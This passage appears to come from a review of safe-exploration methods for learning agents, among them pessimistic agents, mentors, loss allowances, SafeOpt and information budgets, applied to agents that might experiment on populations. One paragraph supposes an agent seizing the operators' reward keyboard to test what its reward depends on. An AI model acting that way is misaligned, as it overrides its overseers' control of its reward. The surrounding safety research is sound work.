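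Gains that large may be impossible, and a realistic limit on them would end the series, but only if the agent's world-models include that limit. If the agent believes that an experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of multiplying the future's welfare by 10,000, and will otherwise destroy everything, it expects ten times as much welfare from going ahead as from doing nothing. If it believes that the future could be at most 500 times as good, it expects only half as much welfare from going ahead as from doing nothing, and it declines. Its decision therefore depends on a guess about the best possible future, which is very hard to test.

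Bostrom likewise argues that if extra years and greater mental powers never lose their value, even a small chance of living for billions of subjective years could outweigh everything else for an individual who maximises expected utility.

Designers could make the agent averse to risk by having it maximise the expected value of a function that rises ever more slowly with total welfare. With a square root, the experiment that might raise W by 20% has an expected gain of 0.95% and an expected loss of 1%, so the agent narrowly refuses. With a logarithm, it would refuse any experiment with a chance of reducing total welfare to zero. Either agent would sometimes turn down a gamble that raised expected total welfare, so neither would be welfare-maximising in the sense used here.

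## What does a pessimistic agent avoid, and what does it fail to learn?

A pessimistic agent judges each option by the worst outcome that plausible world-models predict. In a bandit problem, it uses the option's lower confidence bound, which is the estimated value minus the margin of error that the upper-confidence-bound rule adds. The table gives these bounds for the three policies in the earlier example.

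| Policy | Average welfare | Times tried | Margin of error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established policy | 0.60 | 900 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Modest pilot | 0.55 | 96 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Drastic programme | 0.20 | 4 | 1.86 | −1.66 |

The agent now chooses the established policy and will keep choosing it unless that policy's results get much worse. If the drastic programme would average 0.80 in the long run, the agent would not find out. About 145 more tries with that average would raise the programme's lower bound above the established policy's, but someone other than the agent would have to run them.

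### Learning from old records

An agent that can't collect new data has nothing to gain from exploring. Suppose a hospital wants to use its patient records to find the best treatments without experimenting on anyone, a problem researchers call offline reinforcement learning. An optimistic agent would recommend the treatments with the least data.

Choosing the treatment with the best average can also go badly wrong, as Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) explain in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* Suppose doctors gave 10,000 patients a treatment with a true average effect of 0.5, and gave 100 useless treatments to one patient each. If individual results have a standard deviation of 1, the highest result among the useless treatments will typically be about 2.5, and the agent will almost certainly pick a useless one. If the agent instead subtracts a penalty of 3/√n from each average,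 where n is the number of patients given that treatment, the good treatment scores about 0.47, and the chance that any useless one beats it is about 3%.

Jin and colleagues' penalty is an exploration bonus with its sign flipped. They prove that if no estimate is off by more than its penalty, the pessimistic agent falls short of the best policy by at most twice the total penalty along that policy's path. In the example, this limit is 2 × 0.03 = 0.06, however poor the data on the useless treatments are. But if only one patient had received the best treatment, the limit would be 6, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

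They also prove that, for one broad class of problems, no method has a much better worst case. This is weaker support for pessimism than it seems, because *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) shows that in bandit problems with a fixed number of tries per option, pessimistic, greedy and even optimistic rules can all come close to the best possible worst case. The best option may have hardly any data, and then no rule can do well. Pessimism has an advantage when the records cover good options well, as they might if the doctors were skilled. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats pessimism as a standard design principle for offline learning, but also warns that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered options even if they are valuable.

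If an agent can keep learning after it starts to act, whether it should be pessimistic depends on how long it will be deployed. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies bandit agents that start with old data and then gather their own. Pessimistic agents, which choose actions by the lower confidence bounds on their rewards, do better in short deployments. Optimistic agents, which use the upper bounds, explore too much at first but do better in long deployments because they eventually approach the best performance.

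*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple case where pessimism hurts. An agent has data on an option that works half the time and none on the only alternative. If its penalty for uncertainty is large enough, the agent never tries the alternative. A Bayesian agent without the penalty tries the alternative for a while and then settles on whichever option looks better.

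Suppose every success rate for the alternative is equally likely, and the agent has 100 rounds. An agent that tries the alternative 10 times before choosing can expect about 60 successes, compared with 50 for the pessimist. The agent that experiments can expect 45 if the alternative never works and 100 if it always does.

Ni and colleagues also built a practical algorithm without explicit pessimism and tested it on 33 standard datasets. Overall, it performed about as well as the leading conservative methods, with new records on seven datasets and its best results on low-quality data. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) also drops pessimism, partly because pessimism may stop agents from generalising beyond their data. These findings count against pessimism as a default, but they come from settings where a failed attempt does limited damage.

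### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised pessimist for environments of any kind, including those with traps. It has a probability for each of its world-models, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. It also has a mentor, a person or trusted policy that chooses the action when the agent defers. At each step, the agent does the following:

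1. Rank the world-models by their current probability, and take them from the top until they cover more than a share β of the agent's belief.
2. Calculate each policy's expected future reward under each of these models, and find the policy whose worst result is best.
3. Draw one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculate how well that mentor would do in that world.
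4. Let the mentor choose the action if this beats the worst case from step 2 by more than a random positive margin, or if that worst case is zero. Otherwise, follow the policy from step 2.

In step 2, the agent chooses the policy π that maximises min_ν V(π, ν), where ν ranges over the models it has kept. Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent, which inspired the design, uses a max instead of the min. The design includes a mentor because a pessimist wouldn't explore by itself. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero.

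Without the mentor, and with β = 0.95, the agent in the untested health programme example keeps both the good and bad models if they are equally likely. In the worst case, the programme lowers each person's welfare by 1.2 units and the trial on 10,000 people loses 12,000 units. The agent therefore declines both the programme and the trial, even though the trial was worth 494,000 units.

If the agent is 96% sure that the programme is good, however, the good model alone covers more than 95% of its belief, so it drops the bad model and sees no benefit in a trial. If a trial would cause any delay, the agent treats everyone at once, for an expected 912,000 units. A welfare-maximising agent would run the trial first and expect about 959,500, if the delay were short. The pessimist would still treat everyone at once even if the model it dropped predicted that the programme would kill them all. Pessimism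 protects people only from disasters predicted by the models that the agent keeps, so β has to be very close to 1.

### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened in the agent's experience. With a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E × w(μ)),

the agent never causes E for the first time. Either the mentor takes the action that makes E happen, or E never happens.

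Here μ is the true environment, and w(μ) is the probability the agent gives it at the start. To define c_E, imagine a doomed world that is identical to the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. The agent's initial probability for the doomed world, divided by its initial probability for the true one, is c_E. The proof works roughly as follows:

1. Until E happens, both worlds predict exactly the same observations. No evidence can favour one over the other, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at c_E.
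2. The true world's probability seldom collapses. The chance that it ever falls to a tenth of its starting value is at most 10%, the chance that it ever falls to a hundredth is at most 1%, and so on.
3. The models that the agent leaves out have a total probability of less than 1 − β. If the doomed world's probability is higher than that, the agent must have kept it.
4. In the doomed world, any action that causes E earns nothing from then on. The agent therefore prefers any policy with a worst case above zero, and if there isn't one, the mentor chooses.

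Suppose β = 0.9999, c_E = 0.01 and w(μ) = 0.1. The doomed world starts with a probability of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the agent leaves out models with a total probability of less than 0.0001. The doomed world can drop out only if its probability falls to a tenth of its starting value. The chance of that is at most 10%, so the guarantee is 90%. To raise it to 99%, the designers would have to set β to 0.99999.

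The pessimist avoids a new event because it might end all reward. This reasoning is almost the reverse of the proof that an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything in case the next attempt brings perfect rewards forever. Neither agent can rule out its imagined world without acting.

Cohen and Hutter's agent may avoid traps that an ordinary expected-welfare calculation would miss, because its models include an imaginary trap triggered by every new event up to some level of complexity. The designers need only an upper limit on the computation required to recognise the disaster they fear, not a description of it. Cohen, posting as michaelcohen (2020), gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead" in a forum post that shares the paper's title, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*.

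For drastic experiments, E could simply be starting a trial with more than 10,000 subjects. If the mentor has never run such a trial, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to do so.

Cohen and Hutter also describe an experiment on the reward itself. Suppose human operators enter the agent's reward at a keyboard. The agent might consider two explanations, that its reward depends on how satisfied the operators are or that it depends only on which keys somebody presses. A Bayesian agent could benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that still considers both explanations expects little reward from doing so, because in the worst case its reward depends on the operators' satisfaction, and seizing the keyboard would leave them dissatisfied. Cohen and Hutter offer this argument only as informal motivation.

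### Limits of the guarantee

The proof does not require E to be bad. The first cure for cancer and the first engineered plague are both unprecedented, and an agent pessimistic enough to avoid one will probably avoid the other if its doomed worlds for the two are about equally likely. The mentor could still take the first step towards a cure. But once the mentor has run one harmful trial, the theorem no longer assures us that the agent will avoid running more of the same kind.

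The theorem covers actions that make E happen immediately. Covering a slow poison requires a different event, such as "the agent takes an action that will probably kill people later". As michaelcohen points out, recognising that event may take more computation than recognising the deaths themselves, so the guarantee might not apply to it.

More complex events also require more pessimism. Suppose the agent halves a world-model's initial probability for each extra bit in its description. Adding 20 bits to the description of E then makes c_E about a million times smaller, and 1 − β has to shrink by the same factor to preserve the guarantee. The true world's initial probability, w(μ), may also be tiny. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could first act alone for a long time, and the agent could then treat the beliefs it has formed by that point as its starting point.

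As β approaches 1, the agent considers a growing number of doomed worlds. Nearly every action is new in some respect, so the agent can take fewer actions without the mentor. In the post, michaelcohen admits that it isn't clear how useful the agent would be once it was pessimistic enough for people to be confident in its safety. Rohin Shah agrees in a comment that avoiding extreme actions in new situations would do much to prevent catastrophe. But he doubts that a method that uses no information about people's values could rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other AI systems.

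Cohen and Hutter argue that people often overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% likely to be real, and that a 99% pessimistic agent could use these patterns. In a toy example, a mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 0.5. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, however high its pessimism β is. It can therefore outperform its mentor, but only with actions the mentor has already demonstrated.

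The guarantee also requires the true world to be among the agent's world-models. A set large enough to make this a safe assumption is far too large for any computer to handle, and michaelcohen acknowledges that approximations might ruin the safety results. One idea in the post is to give an adversary the agent's plan and have it search for a simple world-model that fits past observations but makes the plan look foolish. In a later thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, Cohen (2023) extended the approach to agents that imitate a demonstrator and developed a faster way to estimate uncertainty, though the pessimistic agents in the thesis are still idealised.

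### Abstaining without a mentor

A mentor may be unavailable, or too expensive to provide for every system. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing. In each of T rounds, the agent observes a situation described by n numbers. It can then abstain, for a reward of exactly 0, or commit, which means carrying out a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. If the agent abstains, it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had committed.

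Two assumptions make learning possible. The first is that committing is worth more than 0 in a familiar situation, at distance zero. The second is that the reward for committing changes by at most L for each unit of distance between situations, so the agent knows that a slightly unfamiliar situation can't be disastrous. Plaut's earlier "Heaven or Hell" problem had no such limit.

Liaw and Plaut prove that ordinary exploration can be unsafe even under these assumptions. If the situations are so varied that their average distance is infinite, there is a reward function for which any agent that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. One such function makes committing worth 1 minus L times the distance. Standard bandit algorithms start by trying every option once, so they have infinite expected regret in this case.

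Caution can't always help, though. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, every situation is at a distance of 1,000, and L is 1. Committing might earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time. An agent that commits even once could lose 999, and one that never commits could miss 1,000 in gains. In general, when every situation is at distance T, no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss per round shrinks to zero.

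Their algorithm is designed for the cases in between:

1. Draw a trusted region with a radius of ln T around the familiar situation, and divide it into small cubes.
2. Abstain whenever the situation is outside the region.
3. Inside the region, commit and record the result, unless the evidence from that cube already shows that committing is harmful. In that case, always abstain there.

The agent gives up on a cube only when the upper confidence bound on its reward, with an allowance for variation within the cube, is below zero. So it is optimistic inside the trusted region, although it is pessimistic outside. The region's radius limits the loss from a mistake inside it. If L is 1, a single commitment can lose about 7 units when T is 1,000 and about 21 when T is a billion. A longer future justifies larger risks, as in the calculations of trial size.

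If situations arise independently from a fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of the order of

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The first part is the cost of learning inside the region, and the second is the cost of abstaining outside it. Average regret per round shrinks to zero, but this can be extremely slow. Leaving out the logarithms, cutting the first part's average tenfold takes 1,000 times as many rounds if one number describes a situation, and a trillion times as many if ten numbers do. A medical patient would probably need more than ten.

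Liaw and Plaut ran simulations in which each situation was a single number, with up to 500,000 rounds per run, and repeated each run 10 times. Situations came from either a Gaussian distribution, where extremes are rare, or a Cauchy distribution, where they are fairly common. Committing was worth either 1 everywhere or 1 minus the distance. A standard optimistic algorithm did well in three of the four combinations but terribly in the fourth, where extreme situations were common and committing in them was harmful. The cautious algorithm did well in all four.

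The agent still loses value by being cautious. When situations are drawn from a Cauchy distribution over 500,000 rounds, about 5% of them fall outside the trusted region. If committing is worth 1 in every situation, the agent forgoes roughly 24,000 units and never discovers its mistake. Liaw and Plaut describe the simulations as basic illustrations and note that the algorithm needs to know L and σ in advance. The algorithm also cannot handle true traps, because in their model a long enough future can make up for any single loss.

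### When doing nothing is the disaster

Abstaining is always safe in Liaw and Plaut's model, but it may not be for an agent responsible for a population. Suppose a disease will lower everyone's welfare by 10 units. A new drug has a 90% chance of preventing the whole loss and a 10% chance of increasing it to 11. Under Cohen and Hutter's rule with β = 0.95, a pessimistic agent compares a worst case of −11 with a certain −10 and withholds the drug. A welfare-maximising agent would give everyone the drug because the expected loss would then be only 1.1 units per person, 8.9 less than if the drug were withheld.

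Pessimism can also lead to drastic action. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 6% chance that an illness will lower everyone's welfare by 50 units, and that otherwise it is harmless. A drug would certainly prevent the illness, but its side effects would lower everyone's welfare by 40 units. With β = 0.95, the agent keeps both models and gives everyone the drug, because the worst case is −40 with the drug and −50 without it. It does this even though doing nothing would lower welfare by only 3 units per person on average.

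Cohen and Hutter's full agent, with its doomed worlds, would be much more reluctant to give everyone an unprecedented drug. This can be a problem in an emergency, such as a new plague that will kill everybody unless the agent does something nobody has done before. In the doomed world, the new action would end all reward at once, whereas waiting brings some reward before everyone dies, so an agent acting on its own would wait. Because its worst case is so low, though, the agent is more likely to defer to the mentor, who might still act in time. A comment on *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* calls this "an interesting sort of conservative" because the agent won't take extreme action even in extreme circumstances.

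The loss from never learning is less visible than the loss from a plague, but it can be just as large. In the example of the three policies, trying the drastic programme 20 more times had an expected loss of 7.4 units. With a million periods to go, the expected gain is about 10,000 units, and an agent that follows the lower-bound rule gives it up.

Refusing the 20 tries would be a very bad choice if a failed programme only wasted a few periods. But if the tries had more than about a 1.6% chance of ending all later welfare, even an agent that maximised expected welfare would be right to refuse them. An agent following the lower-bound rule refuses them in either case.

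## Can exploration be tied to a safe baseline or left to a mentor?

A pessimistic agent may turn down a useful trial that needs few resources because it knows too little about the trial. Other designs let an agent keep learning but restrict how it explores. Some limit how much worse it can do than a known, acceptable policy, called the baseline. Others confine it to places it can get back from or to options backed by good evidence of safety, and some leave exploration to a mentor.

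### An allowance for losses

In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) describe the manager of a fictional company called Zonlex. She wants a bandit algorithm to improve the company's website, but Zonlex can't afford to fall more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point, and standard algorithms experiment wildly at first. Wu and colleagues therefore require that, after every round t,

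total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × t × (average reward of the baseline),

where α is the share of the baseline's reward that the agent may give up. For Zonlex, α is 0.1.

Suppose α is 0.05 and the baseline earns 100 units a round. Each round the agent follows the baseline, it earns 5 units more than the rule requires, and it can use this surplus later. After 200 such rounds it can run one trial that could lose 1,000 units compared with the baseline, and after 20,000 rounds it can risk 100,000.

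So the rule delays drastic experiments but doesn't forbid them. In the example of the untested health programme, the trial on 10,000 people could lose 12,000 units, and treating all one million people at once could lose 1.2 million. The allowance for losses grows by 5 units a round, so a patient agent could run the trial after 2,400 rounds or the full programme after 240,000. The rule also doesn't restrict who bears the loss, so the agent could let all of it fall on a few people.

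Wu and colleagues' model rules out very large single losses by assuming that every option's average reward is between 0 and 1. If 0 on that scale means earning nothing, the worst possible round in the example would earn 0 instead of 100 and use up 95 units of the allowance, which the agent could save in 19 rounds. Real policies have no such floor, so the rule could prevent drastic experiments only if it also capped the loss from a single trial.

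The simplest way to obey the rule is to follow the baseline until the allowance would cover the likely losses of an ordinary bandit algorithm, then switch to that algorithm. Wu and colleagues call this BudgetFirst and show that it can multiply regret many times over. Their better algorithm, Conservative UCB, does the following in each round:

1. Find the option with the highest upper confidence bound.
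2. Estimate what the allowance would be after trying it, using lower confidence bounds for all uncertain rewards.
3. Try the option if the estimate is zero or more. Otherwise, follow the baseline.

The agent uses optimistic estimates to choose what to try and pessimistic ones to check that trying it would keep total welfare close enough to the baseline's. In the earlier example, the agent had to choose between an established policy, a modest pilot and a drastic programme, and the upper-confidence-bound rule would try the drastic programme immediately. With α = 0.05, the established policy as the baseline and the same margins of error as before, Conservative UCB would first run the established policy for about 500 more rounds. It needs this many mainly because it can't yet be sure that the 96 tries of the pilot went well. It would then run the established policy for about 19 more rounds before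 each further try of the drastic programme.

For K options and n rounds, the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of the order of

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where μ₀ is the baseline's average reward and L grows very slowly with n. The second term is the price of the rule. Halving α doubles it, but it hardly grows with time, so the average loss per round still shrinks towards zero. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, even if it has to meet the requirement only at the end.

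This favourable result depends on α staying fixed. If α were 1/n, the agent's total allowance would equal one round of the baseline's reward, so the agent could learn almost nothing.

How often somebody checks the allowance matters too. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) tests a variant that must meet the requirement only at certain checkpoints, so its allowance can go negative between them. That might suit a company with cash reserves, but a drastic experiment could begin and end between two checkpoints.

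A more serious difficulty arises when actions change the agent's situation. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the rule to such problems and points out that returning to the baseline policy may not immediately rebuild the allowance. Suppose an agent has an allowance of 1,000 units and runs an experiment that loses no reward at the time but permanently lowers the baseline policy's reward from 100 units a round to 90. The rule still requires 95, so the agent loses 5 units of its allowance in every round on the baseline. After 200 rounds it has none left, and it will then break the rule unless it has found a better policy.

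### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel criticised the assumption that agents can always recover, and proposed that agents explore only in ways that are likely to let them recover. They call a policy δ-safe if an agent following it and recalled at a random time can return to its starting state with probability at least δ, according to its own beliefs. Among δ-safe policies, the agent picks the one with the highest expected reward plus exploration bonus.

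Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. This condition rules out every unsafe policy, but also some safe ones.

They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater it couldn't leave. The table shows how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, had fallen after 15,000 steps.

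| Required chance of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Even under the strictest of the three requirements, the rover learned more than twice as much, so safety and learning needn't conflict when a trap would end exploration. But the rover learned by far the most when it could accept a 30% chance of not getting back, a risk that might be reasonable for a rover but hardly for a whole population.

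Returning is also hard to define for an agent that experiments on people. If the agent has to restore society exactly, it can't run any trial in which somebody might die, but under a looser condition, like Ryabko and Hutter's, deadly trials can count as recoverable. The designers would have to specify which losses count as irreversible, and the agent would be free to inflict any they left out.

### Growing a safe set

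Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, instead require each trial to meet a minimum standard. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, needs at least one option that is known to be safe, a threshold h that no option's expected result may fall below, and a limit L on how quickly expected results can change from one option to a similar one. It certifies a new option if, for some option it has already certified,

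(lower confidence bound of the certified option) − L × (distance to the new option) ≥ h.

Suppose a doctor is looking for the best dose of a drug. The safety threshold is zero, a dose of 10 mg raises welfare by at least 4 units, and the effect changes by at most 2 units per milligram. SafeOpt then certifies every dose from 8 to 12 mg as safe. If tests show that 12 mg raises welfare by at least 3 units, it certifies doses up to 13.5 mg. At each step, it looks at the certified doses that might be the best or might let it certify more, and tests the one whose effect is most uncertain.

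Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tests an option whose expected result is below the threshold, and that it eventually finds one almost as good as the best it can safely reach. But the best reachable option may be much worse than the best overall. If the drug does harm at doses between 15 and 20 mg but cures the disease at 25 mg, the agent will never discover the cure. Sui and colleagues point out that no algorithm with the same limited precision could certify anything outside the reachable set as safe.

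This restrains the agent much more than an allowance does. Each trial has to meet the threshold separately, so the agent can't use good results from a thousand cautious trials to offset one terrible one. It has to work up to a drastic option through similar, milder ones, and stop if any step looks too risky.

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt in simulations on two existing datasets. The first contained film ratings, and the algorithms had to avoid recommending films that a user would rate below average. For a user who liked *Return of the Jedi*, an algorithm with no safety rule made an unsafe choice on its fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, while SafeOpt's first four were all safe. The second dataset came from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal injuries, where a bad choice of electrodes is often painful. The unrestricted algorithm again soon made unsafe choices,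 while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the options it could reach.

Later methods have the same limit. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) chooses its tests differently but still aims for the best option in the largest safe set it can reach from its starting point. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) requires the agent to stay within a safe set and be able to return. On a smaller patch of Mars, 120 by 70 metres, its simulated rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. A simulated rover without the return requirement soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target.

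All these guarantees depend on the limit L being right. If the drug's effect could change by 10 units per milligram, the 12 mg dose that SafeOpt certified could lower welfare by 16 units. Traps often occur where a small change makes a huge difference. For example, an infection that each patient passes on to 0.9 others on average dies out, while one passed on to 1.1 others can become an epidemic. An agent that had tested only the milder infection could badly underestimate the danger of the more contagious one.

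### Starting from a safe policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, apply similar ideas to robots that must make long sequences of decisions. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that someone has trained in a simulator or on old data. The designers measure harm as a cost, separate from the reward, and set a limit on the expected cost of each episode. At every step, SOOPER does the following:

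1. Let the policy that it is currently learning propose an action.
2. Add the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy.
3. Take the action if the total is below the limit. Otherwise, let the cautious policy choose.

If the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 6, the agent can take an action with an estimated further cost of 3, but not one with an estimated further cost of 5. (This leaves out discounting.)

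The agent does its risky planning inside a learned simulation. An episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would earn from there. It therefore has a reason to look for plans that earn more without triggering a takeover. It also gets a bonus for actions with uncertain effects, which leads it to collect data that can help prove more policies safe.

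The proofs assume that random disturbances follow a Gaussian distribution, that the effects, rewards and costs of actions change smoothly at known maximum rates, and that the environment is regular enough for the agent to generalise from limited data. They also require the agent's uncertainty estimates to be reliable, and the cautious policy to stay within the cost limit under every world-model that the agent considers plausible at the start. Under these assumptions, Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, and that the average regret per episode, measured against the best policy that respects the limit, shrinks towards zero.

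In five simulated tasks, the physics differed from those the agent's cautious policy had trained on. Of the algorithms compared, only SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks, and it performed at least as well as any other algorithm that stayed within the limit on a given task. Wendl and colleagues then tested it on a real remote-controlled racing car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the car stayed within the limit throughout and ended up earning roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy.

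This is good evidence that a robot can improve a lot without dangerous exploration, at least if it begins with a decent policy. But the system starts over between episodes, while an agent that experiments on a society gets only one run. Wendl and colleagues list learning from a single run without resets as an open problem.

Unlike the allowance in conservative bandits, SOOPER's cost limit doesn't accumulate from one episode to the next. It applies to the expected cost, so it can permit a rare disaster. For example, a 0.1% chance of a cost of 5,000 adds only 5 to the expected cost, which is within a limit of 10. The agent will also never adopt a policy whose true expected cost is above the limit, regardless of how much reward it would bring.

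### Letting a mentor explore

Along with their theorem that an agent that tries everything in a dangerous world ends up destroyed or incapacitated, Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. They call it Mentee. It has beliefs about both the environment and the mentor's policy, and it defers with a probability of

Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min(1, η × V(m, k)/m),

added up over every length m and every k from 0 to m − 1. Here V(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain by letting the mentor act for m steps, and η is a constant that sets how readily it defers. Including recent expectations makes it more likely that the mentor stays in control long enough to finish a useful sequence of actions. If Mentee expects 2 bits from a single step and η is 0.1, that term alone adds 1/2 × 0.2, or 10 percentage points, to the chance of deferring.

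Cohen and colleagues prove two results for any environment with computable probabilities, provided that Mentee doesn't keep becoming more farsighted and that the mentor's true policy is among those it considers:

- The probability that Mentee defers approaches zero.
- In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.

The first result holds because Mentee has only a finite amount to learn, like Inq, the agent that goes on informative expeditions. The second holds because Mentee eventually predicts accurately what the mentor's policy would earn, so if its own plans kept earning less, it would notice and change them.

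Mentee was tested in a simulated 10 × 10 grid. Some cells gave a reward of 1 on 75% of visits, and others were traps that gave −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq. The asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on only about 6.7% of steps.

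The comparison favours Mentee, because only Mentee had access to a mentor who knew where the traps were. It shows that a little guidance can be very valuable, and that an agent can outperform a mentor who is safe but aimless. It doesn't show that Mentee's rule for deferring is better than other ways of consulting the same mentor.

For drastic experiments, a bigger problem is what Mentee does when it isn't deferring. It then follows the plan with the highest expected reward by its own beliefs, and that includes the value of anything it would learn on the way. With even odds that the health programme is good, Mentee could therefore run the trial on 10,000 people itself. Leaving exploration to a mentor removes the exploration bonus, but it doesn't remove the value of information. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still destroy itself by generalising badly while it pursues reward.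 (Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which also has a mentor, is much more reluctant to do anything new on its own.)

An agent could instead take an action in a given state only if the mentor has done so before, as in a 2019 design by Vanessa Kosoy that Cohen and colleagues describe. This prevents unprecedented experiments, but it requires a world with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe.

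Alternatively, the agent could propose actions and the mentor could veto dangerous ones. Cohen and colleagues think this works better if the mentor can recognise danger. But they point out that people avoid many disastrous sequences of actions only because these are too complex or unfamiliar to occur to them. A person who would never think of releasing a particular microbe might not see the danger if an agent suggested it.

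### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

Plaut and colleagues used the "Heaven or Hell" problem to show that no agent can guarantee good results on its own, and proved that an agent can do so with a mentor's help. Their agent may face infinitely many different situations, has no resets and starts with no knowledge of its environment. At any step, it can ask the mentor what to do in the current situation. They measure regret as the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same place.

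Besides standard assumptions from learning theory, the result needs an assumption called local generalisation. This requires a measure of how similar two situations are, and what the agent learns in one situation must carry over to similar ones, though less reliably as they become less alike. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks for help when its situation is unlike any it has seen.

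Plaut and colleagues prove that the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both approach zero as the number of steps increases. They believe this may be the first proof that an agent can earn high reward while becoming self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and high-stakes world without resets.

The guarantee can take effect very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, total regret grows roughly with

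T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

With one number, cutting the bound on average regret tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps. With ten numbers, it takes 10²² times as many. Real agents may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

The design solves "Heaven or Hell" only as well as the mentor does. If the mentor knows which action leads to Heaven, the agent can ask and do the same. If the mentor chooses Hell, the agent has no regret as long as it matches the mentor. The agent can also learn from a bad mentor to run harmful trials. Chester Southam, who had patients injected with cancer cells without telling them, would have been a dangerous mentor for a medical agent.

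A mentor who occasionally tries something better can teach the agent more. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy proved that an agent can approach the best possible reward even with a poor mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. But this requires the mentor to explore, and to know beforehand which actions are safe. If nobody knows whether an untested health programme is safe, a cautious mentor will never try it. An agent that never tries it either will have no regret by Plaut and colleagues' measure, even if the programme would have helped everyone.

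## Can the amount an agent learns be given a budget?

Allowances against a baseline and rules for deferring to a mentor limit learning only indirectly. Designers could instead give the agent an information budget, a cap on how much it may learn or what it may do to learn. The budget could limit the bits the agent learns, the number of trials or subjects, the expected harm from trials, or which questions it may ask. The table applies these limits to the untested health programme.

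| What the budget caps | Trial on 10,000 people | Programme for one million people at once |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Subjects | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected harm to subjects | 1,000 units | 100,000 units |
| Questions | Does the programme work? | Does the programme work? |

Neither a cap on the number of bits an agent learns nor a list of permitted questions distinguishes between the two plans. But information is the quantity with the best-developed mathematics.

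### How much there is to learn

Suppose an agent has 1,024 candidate policies and thinks each is equally likely to be the best. Finding the best one takes 10 bits of information, because each of ten yes-or-no answers can halve the list. This figure is the entropy of the optimal action, H(A\*), which measures only the agent's uncertainty about which policy is best.

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, used this quantity to limit the regret of a rule that dates from 1933. At each step, Thompson sampling draws one world-model at random, according to its probability, and takes the action that would be best if that model were true. Over T periods, its expected regret is at most

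√(Γ × H(A\*) × T),

with H(A\*) in nats. Γ is an upper limit on the ratio of squared regret to information that information-directed sampling minimises.

By the definition of Γ, expected regret in any period is at most √(Γ × information gained in that period). The agent can't gain more than H(A\*) in total, and the limit on total regret is highest if it gains an equal share, H(A\*)/T, in every period. The bound is therefore T × √(ΓH(A\*)/T), or √(ΓH(A\*)T).

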